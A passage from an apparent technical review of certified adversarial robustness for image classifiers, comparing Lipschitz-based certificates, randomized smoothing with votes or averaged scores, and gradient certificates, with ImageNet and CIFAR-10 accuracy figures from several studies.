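A certificate based on L no longer works for a model that returns only labels, because it needs the scores. It also needs a proven bound on L, which requires knowing the architecture and weights. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but that the constant is unknown after ordinary training. Useful values require special layers and training.

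With a known L, smoothing may not be necessary. The difference between the two highest scores, divided by √2 L, is a certified l2 radius that takes one run of the network to compute and has no failure probability. The disadvantage is lower accuracy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives a recent comparison on ImageNet at radius 0.14, where randomized smoothing reaches 56% certified accuracy with 2,000 runs per image and a Lipschitz network reaches 35% with one. The gap is only a rough guide because the architectures differ and the smoothing result allows a failure probability of 0.05.

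Averaging scores instead of counting votes can also reduce the radius before the Lipschitz constant increases it. Li and colleagues object to an earlier group of score-based certificates on these grounds, since treating each prediction as fully confident raises p if the network usually predicts the right class under noise. In the numerical example, the ramp's average score is 0.8, but its score is above one half everywhere beyond its midpoint, so with two classes it wins 84% of the votes. The standard value-only certificate then gives σΦ⁻¹(0.84) = 0.99σ, the same radius as the best use of the Lipschitz constant. For this network, knowing L only recovers what averaging the scores had lost. Other networks could gain more than voting provides, but the 2025 experiment compares two score-based certificates and does not include ordinary voting.

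### Gradient certificates after 2022

Reviewers have mostly objected to the amount of computation gradient certificates require. In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) conclude that computing local information such as gradients adds heavily to an already compute-intensive procedure and brings only bounded gains. This fairly describes the sample counts, although the gradient estimate itself reuses the votes for p. Kumari and colleagues also note that double sampling adds overhead, but the extra work there is mainly numerical, since Li and colleagues kept the total number of samples the same.

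Recent work on smoothing still uses only p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* and *RRISE*, both from 2026, start from the value-only bound and aim to reduce the computation needed for certification, which leaves few samples for estimating a gradient. With 2,000 samples per ImageNet image, the estimator of Mohapatra and colleagues would have an error in m² several times the largest possible value of m², so the gradient could not help.

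Better base classifiers have raised certified accuracy far more than the gradient could. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove noise from images before classifying them with a vision transformer, a large attention-based classifier. Delattre and colleagues measured the combined model's certified accuracy with the standard value-only procedure and only 10,000 samples per ImageNet image. The table compares the result at radius 0.5 with the earlier classifiers.

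| ImageNet base classifier, value-only certificate | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Trained with Gaussian noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% |
| Adversarially trained (Salman and colleagues) | 56% |
| Diffusion model and vision transformer (Carlini and colleagues) | 70% |

That is an increase of about 20 percentage points since 2019. An exact gradient of zero at every image would have added about 4 points to Cohen and colleagues' classifier at σ = 0.25.

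Delattre and colleagues then improved the statistics in Carlini and colleagues' system. They replaced votes with scores, chose for each image how to convert the network's raw outputs into scores, and used a confidence bound that is tighter when the scores vary less. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% with 100,000 samples. On ImageNet, it rose by 0.3 points at radius 0.5 and 2.3 points at radius 1. However, the guarantee is weaker, because the certificate covers only the conversion chosen for the original image, and the procedure might choose a different one for a perturbed image.

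In principle, a gradient certificate could be added to any of these base classifiers. But a better classifier has a higher p at most images, which leaves less for the gradient to improve.
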